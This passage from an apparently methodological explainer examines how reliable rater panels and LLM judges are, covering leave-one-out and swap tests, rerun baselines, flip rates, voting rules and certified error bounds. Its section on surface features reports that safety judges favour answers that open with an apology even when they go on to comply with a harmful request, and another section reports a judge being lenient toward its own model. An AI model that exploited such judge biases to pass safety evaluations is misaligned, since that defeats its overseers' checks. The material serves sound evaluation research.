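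Of the judges, Nemotron-3-Super disagreed with the others most often. Removing it raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.77 to 0.83 and changed 183 labels, 179 of them to "ambiguous". Those 179 prompts became ties because Nemotron had voted with the majority on them, and removing any other judge changed about as many labels. Young and Moody take the changed labels as evidence that Nemotron's dissent was useful, which may be true, but this test doesn't show it.

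The rise in kappa doesn't show that the remaining raters were more accurate either. Suppose 40 of 200 answers are dangerous. Four raters catch the same 20 of them, a fifth catches all 40, and nobody fails a safe answer. Fleiss' kappa is 0.81. If the team drops the fifth rater as an outlier, kappa rises to 1, but the team loses the only rater who caught the other 20 dangerous answers. The loss doesn't show up in the flip rate, because the majority had already passed those 20 answers. A team that wants to exclude poor raters should set the rule before seeing the votes, ideally using items with known answers, and report agreement both with and without the excluded raters.

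Leaving a rater out can't reveal a mistake that all the raters share, such as the medicines panel's outdated dose limit, because the remaining raters still make it. Kohli's nine judges gave 29 unanimous labels that contradicted the human majority, and removing any one judge would not have changed any of them.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* shows that a ranking can stay the same when the raters change even if the grades behind it are doubtful. The study gave four AI models 50 medical conversations with half of the user's last message removed, and four LLM judges assessed whether the models responded appropriately to the missing information. Removing any one judge left the ranking of the models unchanged. But the stricter of two independent clinicians who checked a sample rejected 8 of the 31 responses in it that all four judges had accepted. The judges may have ranked the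 models correctly while making all of them look safer than they were.

A result can be stable across raters even when their agreement isn't high. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with 17 practicing audiologists on 58 simulated consultations. Two of four raters scored each consultation without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted it. Agreement was only moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.57 for a single rater. But the AI's average lead was 1.35 points on a five-point scale, and it stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 whichever rater the researchers removed.

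All four raters scored the AI higher than the audiologists on average, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. When the same rater scored both versions of a case, the AI got the higher score in 107 of 115 pairs. Raters can favor the AI this consistently and still show only moderate agreement, because a rater who gives everyone low scores reduces the intraclass correlation but doesn't necessarily change the difference between the AI and the audiologists.

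A secondary finding, that the AI's lead was larger in Chinese (1.75 points) than in English (0.91), was less stable. The rater who gave the AI its largest lead scored only Chinese consultations. Without that rater, the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3, which roughly halved the difference between the languages. The raters also used the same scoring criteria that the developers had used to improve the AI. Removing a rater won't show whether those criteria reward habits that don't help patients.

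### Excluding raters with a stake

The medical study originally used GPT-5.5 as its only judge, including for GPT-5.5's own answers. By its count, GPT-5.5 gave an overconfident answer in 14% of conversations, the second-best result of the four models. Grok 4.3 was third with 16%, a difference of one conversation out of 50. When only judges from other companies graded each model, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 30% and Grok's to 21%, and they swapped places.

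Some of this increase came from the GPT-5.5 judge's general leniency. It accepted GPT-5.5's answers 16 percentage points more often than the other three judges did, but it also accepted the other models' answers about 5 points more often. That leaves about 11 points specific to its own model. With so few conversations, this estimate is compatible with no favoritism by GPT-5.5. The evidence of favoritism is somewhat stronger for the four judges together. Their combined preference for their own companies' models was greater than the preference calculated for any of the other 23 pairings of judges with models.

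Excluding each model's own judge also means different judges grade different models, and some judges are stricter than others. Removing the same judge for every model avoids this problem. Removing the GPT-5.5 judge this way also puts GPT-5.5 third, behind Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok.

Human raters can also have a stake in the verdict. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested a system that Stinard designed to retrieve facts from hospital records and help a language model answer questions. For 50 questions, Stinard and two outside physicians graded answers produced with and without the system, not knowing which were which.

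| Rater | Correct without the system | Correct with the system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% | 36 points |
| Outside senior physician | 24% | 54% | 30 points |
| Outside resident | 64% | 66% | 2 points |
| Majority of the three | 40% | 64% | 24 points |

Stinard then excluded the author's own grades and counted an answer as correct only if both outside physicians accepted it. The gain of 22 points suggests that the author's vote hardly mattered, but this test also changed the voting rule from two votes out of three to two out of two. The published counts imply that the gain would have been only 10 points if approval from either physician had been enough. The average of the two physicians' separate gains is 16 points.

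The exclusion therefore doesn't change the direction of the result, but the size of the result depends on how the remaining votes are counted. The resident, the only rater with no earlier relationship to Stinard, saw almost no improvement. With 50 questions, the resident's grades are still compatible with a gain of about 20 points, so this isn't strong evidence against the system. The resident also accepted 65 of the 100 answers, compared with 39 for the outside senior physician and 46 for Stinard, so the physicians may have had different standards for a correct answer.

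### Swapping a rater

Replacing one member of the five-rater panel changes at most one vote on each output, so only the 30 close verdicts can flip. On average, the departing rater voted with the majority on 18 of them. A replacement who fails all 18 would reduce the number of passes from 200 to 182, below the release threshold of 190. A replacement who disagrees with the departing rater on only a tenth of those 18 would reduce it to about 198.

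*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) used swaps to test LLM judges that refereed a scripted war game about an AI security incident. In the game, players propose actions, a judge decides how difficult each action is, and a die roll determines whether it succeeds. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games and kept the die rolls fixed, so any change in the outcome came from the judging.

Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7.9% of outcomes when the judges adjusted a difficulty taken from a rulebook, and 17.5% when they set the difficulty themselves. However, rerunning the same judge also changed 3% to 6% of outcomes with the rulebook and 14% to 16% without it. Two equivalent judges would disagree about as often as the average of their rerun rates. Subtracting that average leaves only about 3 percentage points due to the swap in either case, and nine games are too few to be sure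 of even that. A swap test should therefore include a second run of both judges.

Epstein also tested a panel of four judges, using their median difficulty. Removing one judge changed 3.8% of outcomes on average, so no single judge controlled the panel. Removing a judge is a smaller change than replacing the only judge, and it reuses the other judges' rulings, so the 3.8% includes no rerun noise. The result therefore does not show that the panel was twice as stable as a single judge. A fairer comparison would replace one panel member with a fifth model, which Epstein did not do.

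Most of the changes don't show up in the pass count. The panel reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. The changes canceled out less when Gemini set the difficulty alone, which changed 44 outcomes and reduced the number of successes by 20.

These changes matter most when a conclusion depends on few rulings. One of the war game's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents would resume its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in 6 of 9 games under the rulebook and in as many as 9 under other judging arrangements, and that count changed whenever Epstein reran a judge. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, held in all 9 games under every arrangement, though one rerun reduced this to 8.

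The spread of the four judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's, although Epstein had expected disagreement within the panel to show which outcomes were fragile. Vote margins may not predict which verdicts will change under a different standard, even though they show how many votes would have to change to reverse a verdict.

### Resampling the raters and using a fresh panel

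To resample a panel of five, a computer repeatedly draws five raters from it at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the verdicts each time. One draw might include the first rater twice and leave out the fourth. In the example, outputs that passed by three votes to two would fail in 32% of the resampled panels, and outputs that passed by four to one would fail in 6%. On average, about 12 of the 200 verdicts would flip, leaving 188 passes, below the threshold of 190.

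Resampling estimates how much the result would vary among similar raters, but five people is a small sample for that estimate. Resampling also can't add an opinion that nobody on the panel holds, so the 120 unanimous verdicts never change.

Researchers more often resample the items than the raters. In the medical study, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked best in all 5,000 resamples of the conversations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked worst in 87% of them. This is good evidence that Opus's lead didn't depend on a few lucky conversations. But every resample used the same four judges' grades, so the results don't show how other judges would have ranked the models.

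A new panel is the strongest of these tests because it can bring in opinions that the original raters lacked. Young and Moody could run this test because an earlier panel of five commercial models had already labelled 3,133 of their prompts. Their new panel, which shared no models with the earlier one, chose the same label for 94.5% of those prompts. Both panels reached a decision on 3,031 prompts and contradicted each other on only 72 (2.4%), which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. Most of the other differences were on prompts that the earlier panel had left undecided. The differences were concentrated in one collection of prompts, where the judges within each panel had also disagreed most.

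Young and Moody conclude that the distinction between requests for software and requests for information is real and doesn't depend on a particular set of judges. The result is good evidence that the labels would be similar if other models assigned them. However, both panels received identical instructions with the same eight worked examples, and both included models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Zhipu. If the instructions led every judge to misread a certain kind of request, the two panels would agree on the wrong label, and Young and Moody had no human labels that could have revealed the mistake.

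The choice of new raters therefore matters more than their number. For the medicines team, pharmacists who trained elsewhere and use a different reference would be more likely to catch the outdated dose limit than additional readers of the same handbook. Adding a different kind of rater could also reveal a disagreement about what the grades mean, as happened with SummEval's experts and crowdworkers.

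## Testing the verdict by changing the judging conditions

The same raters can grade the same outputs differently if somebody swaps the order of two answers, rewords the instructions or asks again. A team can test for this by having the raters regrade the outputs under changed conditions and counting the verdicts that flip. To interpret the count, the team has to decide which changes ought to matter and measure how often verdicts flip when nothing has changed.

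| Change | Should a correct verdict change? |
|---|---|
| Running the same judge again | No |
| Swapping the order of two answers | No |
| Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning | No |
| Changing an answer's tone, length or layout | No, unless the raters are grading that feature |
| Using a different grading scale | No, if the pass mark moves with it |
| Adding more rules | Only if one rule limits or overrides another |
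| Applying a stricter rubric | Possibly |
| Supplying new evidence | Possibly |

Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues point out that making a text more formal shouldn't affect a verdict on its accuracy but may well affect one on its tone. The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is relevant. Changing "4 g" to "40 g" in an answer about medicines adds one character and makes the answer dangerous, while rewriting the whole answer in plainer English may leave every dose the same.

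A judge that changes its verdict under a stricter rubric may be correcting a mistake. Ba and colleagues give the example of a request for an eight-character password, where one answer has ten characters and the other has eight. A judge told to pick the better answer might choose the longer one. If it switches when told to reject any answer that breaks an instruction, the second verdict is the correct one.

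### Flip rates and the rerun baseline

Suppose the medicines team rewords the instructions for one of its LLM judges, and 14 of the 200 verdicts change, a flip rate of 7%. But two runs with the original wording differ on 8 answers (4%), and two runs with the new wording differ on 6 (3%). Even if the wording made no difference, the team would expect about 3.5% of verdicts to flip, so only the remaining 3.5 points are evidence that the wording matters.

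This subtraction has an exact meaning. Say the judge passes a particular answer with probability p under the original wording and q under the new one. Two runs with the original wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs with the new wording with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the last figure, and averaging over all the answers, gives

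excess flip rate = average of (p − q)²

An excess of 3.5 points could therefore mean that the verdicts on 7 of 200 answers reversed completely, or that every answer's chance of passing changed by about 19 points.

The excess flip rate depends on the square of the change in each answer's chance of passing, so small shifts hardly affect it. If the new wording lowers every answer's chance of passing from 90% to 80%, the excess is only 1 percentage point, but the pass rate falls by 10 points. The pass rate can also change little when many verdicts flip, as in Epstein's war game, where most of the flips canceled out. A team should therefore report both the excess flip rate and the change in pass rate.

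When a team swaps the order of two answers, it has to track which answer the judge chooses, not which position. A judge that chooses the first answer both before and after the swap has reversed its verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip and trains a simple classifier to predict it from the judge's internal activity during the first judgment, because detecting a flip normally requires judging every pair twice.

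Judges can change their verdicts between identical runs even at temperature zero, so a test still needs a baseline for how often this happens. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version fixed, on one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The likely cause is that cloud servers process requests in varying batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic, although Ayyagari did not test this.

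Gemini's flips came from a minority of close calls. On items where it ever changed its verdict, its flip rate was about 40%, which implies that it did so on roughly one item in eight. Its overall ranking was much steadier. Each top group that Ayyagari checked contained the same models in all ten runs, although adjacent models in the middle of the ranking sometimes swapped places. The two Claude Sonnet judges changed their own top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs.

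Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. If a judge passes an answer 80% of the time, two runs will agree on it 68% of the time, so a single rerun usually misses the inconsistency. Five runs will all agree only 33% of the time. Rerunning the same judge is still a weaker test than adding new judges. Of 15 results that Ayyagari expected in advance, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in every Gemini run but only 8 held for every judge.

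Another useful baseline is a change to the prompt that adds nothing relevant to the verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026) adds a random string of 64 characters to the instructions. It combines the resulting flips with those from reruns and order swaps to form the baseline for tests that put pressure on the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) adds a neutral note to the prompt. The odds of a flip were 4.7 times as high after an order swap as after the neutral note, and 18.3 times as high after a change of sentiment. These are odds ratios, so the actual flip rates depend on the rate with the neutral note. If that rate were 2%, the order swap would flip about 9% of verdicts and the change of sentiment about 27%.

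### What flips and stable verdicts prove

If an output has only one correct grade and an irrelevant change reverses its verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. With a flip rate of f, the average error rate under the two conditions is therefore at least f/2. A flip rate of 20% means an average error rate of at least 10%. (This doesn't apply to pass-or-fail items for which both grades are defensible.)

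A flip rate of zero is compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%. The medicines panel would approve the outdated dose limit whatever the order or wording, because all five raters believe it is correct. Kohli's nine judges likewise counted as about two independent votes regardless of prompt wording or label order.

A verdict that flips under an irrelevant change is therefore weak evidence, but one that holds may still be a stable error.

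Flips help locate mistakes. When Li and colleagues changed how they presented items to their panel of 32 judges, 54% of the votes that flipped on MNLI had originally been wrong, compared with about a third of all votes. On AlphaNLI, wrong votes were more than five times as common among the flips as overall. But the new votes were no more accurate than the old ones. On MNLI, about 700 flips went from wrong to right and about as many went from right to wrong, so a flip is a reason to check the item but not to adopt the second verdict.

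Changing the judging conditions can also flip correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones if the change pushes the judge toward one answer. This happened in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, with an odds ratio of 1.54, largely because most of the cues either favored the worse answer or counted against the better one. Such flips measure how easily a judge can be misled and are poor evidence that its original verdict was wrong.

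### Apologies, fake sources and other surface features

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether surface features sway LLM judges of safety. They used 11 judges from five model families, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The judges compared 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and misinformation, and picked the safer answer or marked a tie.

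The researchers made five changes. They put an apology at the start of an answer, added a fake source, added a closing offer of further help, reworded the answer to make it longer, or swapped the order of the two answers. The apology was for the chatbot being unable to respond, even though the full original answer followed.

In the first test, judges compared each answer with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. For order, the score is the percentage that the answer shown first won minus the percentage it lost. In the second, more realistic test, judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they altered all of its answers.

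| Change | Largest effect against an identical answer | Largest shift in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 97 points in favor (GPT-4 Turbo) | 15 points in favor (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Order | 64 points toward the first answer (Llama 3 8B) | 29 points toward the second answer (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Fake source | 48 points against (Command R) | 8 points against (Command R) |
| Longer wording | 25 points against (GPT-4 Turbo) | 2 points against (Mixtral 8x7B) |
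| Offer of help | 17 points against (Claude 3 Sonnet) | 2 points in favor (Mixtral 8x7B) |

A 15-point shift turns an even contest between two equally safe models into a 65% to 35% win, just because one of them apologizes before giving a harmful answer. Variation between reruns is too small to explain this. At temperature zero, the judges changed up to 5.7% of their votes between runs, but win rates moved by no more than 0.6 points.

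Some of the five changes may be relevant to safety. A fabricated citation can make misinformation more convincing, so judges who marked down responses containing one may have been right. The longer wording also sometimes strengthened a claim. In a text promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, for example, "the evidence is clear" became "the evidence is irrefutable". The two largest effects, which came from apologies and order, don't have this problem.

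A judge's agreement with people did not predict how much these features would sway it. The judges matched the human majority on 62% to 71% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but favored apologies by 66 points in the first test. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement and showed almost no preference for or against apologies. If most of the safe answers in a test set open with an apology, a judge can match the human grades by detecting apologies, but its accuracy will fall sharply on a model that apologizes and then complies with a harmful request.

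Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested a panel that combined Command R Plus, which had been robust to most of the changes, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which had opposite biases about answer order. The panel's verdicts were more stable than those of most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected them. Opposite biases can cancel in a vote, but nine of the 11 judges favored apologies in the first test, so most panels drawn from them would share that bias. The researchers also chose the panel using the same results they tested it on, so it might do worse on new data.

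These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle apologies better. The test is easy to repeat. The medicines team could put "Please consult your doctor" at the start of answers that contain a wrong dose and count how many its raters pass.

### Rules judged alone and in a long list

Many companies give a judge a long list of rules and ask whether an output breaks any of them. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Princeton, November 2026) that judges are more lenient about a rule when it appears in such a list than when it appears alone.

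In one study, six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, graded 500 conversations between people and chatbots against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Each judge graded every conversation five times against each rule alone and five times against the full list. Depending on the judge, the violation rate differed significantly for 37 to 45 of the rules, and it was almost always lower with the full list. Many of the biggest drops were for style rules, such as being concise, but all six judges also became more lenient about a safety-critical rule that forbids a model to pursue objectives other than those it was given.

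A parent asked a chatbot whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. In another case from Liao and colleagues, a chatbot urged a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illegal behavior, but with the full list it judged that the chatbot was encouraging safe behavior.

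A judge can legitimately consider other rules when interpreting one. Courts often interpret a clause in light of the whole statute, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. But courts have to explain how one clause limits another, whereas Haiku's reasoning in the melatonin case cited no rule that permitted the advice. It briefly mentioned that a safety disclaimer might be missing.

The paper also measures how often a judge's overall verdict contradicts its verdicts on individual rules, for example when it finds no violation in a conversation where it had flagged a rule checked on its own. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise would occur even if longer lists had no effect on leniency. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations on each rule, independently. Two separate checks would produce at least one false alarm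 in about 4% of conversations, and 57 checks would do so in 68% (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence of an effect on leniency because it holds the rule constant.

Neither measure shows which verdict was right, since the conversations have no answer key. Some of the leniency may come from the judges dropping false alarms. But all six judges moved mainly toward leniency, which should worry a team that uses a panel. If every judge uses the same long rubric, they may agree more often to pass an output because they all overlook the same violations.

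Asking judges to go through the rules one by one in a single response reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Two revised lists of rules, which stated the order of priority and created exemptions, made about a fifth of conversations newly consistent and 4% newly inconsistent. These fixes make a judge's verdicts agree with each other, but they don't establish that either verdict is correct. The medicines team could have each judge check the most important rules separately, such as those on maximum doses, and test whether the judge catches answers already known to break them.

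### Grading scales

A judge might give the same answer 4 out of 5 on one scale and 7 out of 10 on another. If the pass mark is 80%, the answer passes only on the first scale.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored 150 items from six benchmarks. Agreement between the average human and average LLM scores, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

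The researchers conclude that a 0–5 scale works best, but the gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to justify a general rule, and the ranking varied by task. On MT-Bench, which has open-ended questions, 0–10 gave the best agreement (0.570) and 0–100 the worst (0.470).

They also measured how closely each LLM's own scores matched across the three scales, using every item in the benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.949 on ToxiGen, which covers toxic statements. On MT-Bench it was 0.740, with the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, at 0.479. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of their scores would have differed even on a single scale. Without repeated runs on the same scale for comparison, we can't tell how much of the inconsistency came from changing the scale.

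In the study, pooling different tasks made the LLM raters look more reliable than they were on some of those tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the average score of the six LLMs had a reliability of 0.944 over all the items, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on news summaries. The human averages had reliabilities of 0.899 and 0.930 on the same two tasks. When a pool includes items with very different scores, such as toxic and harmless statements, those differences raise the overall correlation and can hide poor agreement on the harder tasks, an effect the researchers call a "reliability illusion".

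Asking a judge to choose between answers instead of scoring them can also change the verdict. *TrustJudge*, presented at ICLR in 2026, found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores contradicted its own pairwise choices in 23.3% of cases, for example when it scored one answer higher but chose the other in a direct comparison. The paper's method reduced this to 14.9%. Anyone who switches between scores and direct comparisons in a report should not assume the two give the same ranking.

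### SCUR

A panel's responses to changed conditions can also help predict which verdicts are wrong. In October 2026, Ba and colleagues proposed Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), a method that ranks verdicts by their risk of being wrong without using correct grades. It covers choices between two options, A and B, and needs each judge's probability of choosing A as well as its vote.

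The method models those probabilities as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of choosing A = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ + κⱼ + noise

Here qᵢ is the panel's underlying preference on item i, aⱼ is how strongly judge j follows that preference, and bⱼ is that judge's general leaning toward A. Changing a condition, such as swapping the order, shifts every judge by δ and judge j by a further κⱼ. Both shifts are zero under the original conditions.

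Suppose aⱼ is 1, qᵢ is 1.5 and bⱼ is 0.2. The log-odds are 1.7, so the judge chooses A with a probability of about 85%. If swapping the answers shifts every judge's log-odds by −0.5, this probability falls to 77%, and a further shift of −0.4 for this judge alone lowers it to 69%.

SCUR then works as follows:

1. Fit the model to half of the items.
2. For each remaining item, predict every judge's probability from the other judges' responses, so that no judge's own response affects its prediction.
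3. Measure uncertainty, which is highest when the average predicted probability is close to 50%.
4. Measure mismatch, which rises when judges are unsure or when their actual probabilities differ from the predictions.
5. Measure sensitivity, which is how far the shifts δ and κⱼ would move the probabilities for that item.
6. Convert each measurement to a percentile by comparing it with a separate set of unlabelled items.
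7. Combine the three percentiles, u, c and s, into a single score:

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

In one example, four of five judges chose the wrong answer. The item's percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, so its score was 1 − (0.017 × 0.033 × 0.167)^(1/3), or 0.955. That score makes the item a high priority for human review.

Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 judges. They compared it with four simpler scores, such as how evenly the votes split. The table shows the error rate among the half of verdicts each method ranked safest. It also gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5.

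| Benchmark | Errors in all verdicts | Errors in safest half, SCUR | Errors in safest half, best simpler score | AUROC, SCUR | AUROC, best simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 0.732 | 0.728 |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 0.632 | 0.603 |

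SCUR came first every time, but mostly by small margins. The HaluEval and MMLU data had no changed conditions, so the results there come from uncertainty and mismatch alone. The last two benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, and their results varied a lot between random splits.

The method's main advantage is on items where the judges mostly agree. When at least 80% of the judges chose the same answer, SCUR again had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks. In a stricter test, Ba and colleagues compared only items with identical votes, such as two four-to-one verdicts with the same dissenting judge. The vote split can't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones in that test, but the judges' probabilities and their responses to changed conditions still contain useful information. SCUR's average AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.621 for the best simpler score.

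SCUR estimates an item's sensitivity from how a condition usually affects the judges instead of directly counting flips, because its model has no term for how a particular item responds to a particular condition. If swapping the answers reverses the votes on one item, the item's score rises mainly because the reversal pulls qᵢ toward zero, which makes the panel's preference look weaker. A team should therefore also look at the actual flips.

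The larger limitation is that qᵢ measures what the panel prefers, which may not be correct. If all the judges confidently make the same mistake under every condition, all three measurements can be low. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee correctness and recommend using SCUR to decide what people should review first. Even in the safest half of the Chatbot Arena verdicts, nearly one in five contradicted the human preference.

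### Testing agreement with counter-evidence

Swapping the order of two answers gives a panel no reason to question a shared belief, so Wang and colleagues tried giving the raters evidence against their answer. The votes were Qwen3-8B's eight repeated answers to each medical exam question, not grades of another system's output. Of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, 13.4% were wrong.

For each unanimous answer, the model wrote two to four search queries designed to find evidence against it. A search of medical texts then returned up to eight documents. Given these documents, the model answered the question eight more times. The researchers gave it a devil's advocate instruction to re-examine the answer but change it only if the evidence warranted doing so. They counted a flip if the original answer no longer had a majority.

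Across three benchmarks, the counter-evidence flipped 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Further runs on the MedQA questions show that the content of the documents was responsible:

| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and the devil's advocate instruction | 14.0% | 4.2% |
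| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents and the devil's advocate instruction | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| The devil's advocate instruction alone | 0% | 0% |

Asking this model to reconsider without new information was useless, but that may not be true of every model. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers much more readily when given counter-evidence, including up to 28.3% of its correct ones.

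On MedQA, the test flipped just 14 of the 100 wrong answers, and it also flipped about 27 of the 646 correct ones. Only about a third of the flipped answers had been wrong, so a team that automatically rejected every flip would mostly reject correct answers. Of the roughly 705 answers that did not flip, 86 (12.2%) were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all the answers.

This may be because the model wrote its own search queries, so the misconception behind an answer could also shape the search for evidence against it. The medicines team could avoid this by choosing the source itself. Showing its raters the national formulary's current dose table would test the outdated limit much better than asking them to look for objections.

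### The certified error bound

Wang and colleagues also use the test to decide which answers the system should give and which it should leave to a clinician. They score each unanimous answer by how many of the eight new responses kept it and by how well the reasons behind the original eight answers support one another. The system gives an answer only if its score is above a threshold.

To choose the threshold, they use questions with known answers. Suppose they want an error rate of at most 15%. For each candidate threshold, they count the n questions that the system would answer and the E errors among them, then calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 15%:

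P(Binomial(n, 0.15) ≤ E)

They accept the threshold only if this probability is at most 0.125%, which is the usual 5% divided by 40, because they test 20 thresholds for each of two groups of questions. For example, if 200 questions pass a threshold, they accept it only if there are 15 or fewer errors, although a true error rate of 15% would produce about 30. The thresholds chosen this way keep the error rate below 15% with at least 95% confidence.

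On MedQA, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous questions under this 15% bound, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Accepting every unanimous answer would have given an error rate of 13.4%, also below the bound, but the researchers did not have enough data to certify that. With more calibration questions, the system could answer 89% of the unanimous questions under the same bound. It could also meet a 10% limit, but only by answering 22% of them.

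The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from the same population. It covers the average error rate of the answers given, so a particular answer could have more than a 15% chance of being wrong. It also doesn't transfer between settings. When Wang and colleagues pooled two medical benchmarks with different error rates, they could not certify any threshold. The medicines team would need to calibrate on questions from its own users, and recalibrate if the company added a new class of drugs or a regulator changed a dose limit.

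## Choosing a voting rule and reporting the result

A voting rule turns a panel's votes into a verdict, and different rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same votes. Under the medicines team's majority rule, 97% of the answers passed, which was above the 95% threshold for release. Only 94% would have passed if the rule had required a unanimous vote.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose three raters make independent mistakes. Each wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and misses 20% of bad ones. The table shows what happens if 1% of all outputs are bad.

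| Flag an output if | Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater flags it | 14.3% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| A majority flags it | 0.7% | 10.4% | 55.5% |
| All three flag it | 0.01% | 48.8% | 97.6% |

For the last column, imagine 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. A majority flags 896 of the bad outputs and about 718 of the good ones, so 896 of its 1,614 flags, or about 56%, are right. If 10% of outputs were bad, 93% of the majority's flags would be right, even though the raters would be no more accurate.

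The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In those 100,000 outputs, acting on any single flag catches 96 more bad outputs than a majority does but also flags about 13,400 more good ones, so it makes sense only if a miss is at least 140 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring all three flags avoids about 705 of the majority's false alarms but misses 384 more bad outputs, so it makes sense only if a miss is less than about 1.8 times as bad.

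Shared errors change these figures a lot. Suppose each rater still flags 5% of good outputs and misses 20% of bad ones, but these errors include 2% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones that every rater gets wrong. Their other errors are independent.

| Flag an output if | Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater flags it | 10.7% | 10.1% | 7.8% |
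| A majority flags it | 2.3% | 13.1% | 27.9% |
| All three flag it | 2.0% | 36.8% | 24.2% |

Acting on any flag now misses 10.1% of bad outputs instead of 0.8%. Unanimous flags, which were almost always right when errors were independent, are now wrong three times out of four. They are slightly less likely to be right than majority flags, because the stricter rule loses many correct flags but can't remove the false alarms that all three raters share. If the raters always made the same mistakes, all three rules would give the same results as a single rater.

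Jain and colleagues tested 14 LLM judges on feedback for students' programs. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting anything that at least four judges flagged raised this to 30.9%. If each judge had independently caught 25%, the two rules would have caught about 4% and 48%. The real figures are much closer together because the judges tended to notice the same faults. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

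Missing votes also affected the result. The judges gave no usable label in 9.7% of cases. The majority rule required eight passes, so a missing vote effectively counted as a fail. Its estimate of how much of a model's feedback was valid was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the missing labels cut the maximum error to 4.8 points. The results of the four-flag rule, under which a missing vote effectively counts as a pass, hardly changed.

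### The MagicSchool study

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, tried to reduce false alarms from its 21 LLM evaluators. Each evaluator looks for one kind of failure, such as flattery, a factual error or a mishandled crisis. Human analysts review the flags and decide whether the product needs to change. Most flags seemed to be wrong. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures flagged in six months of evaluations and confirmed only 6% of them.

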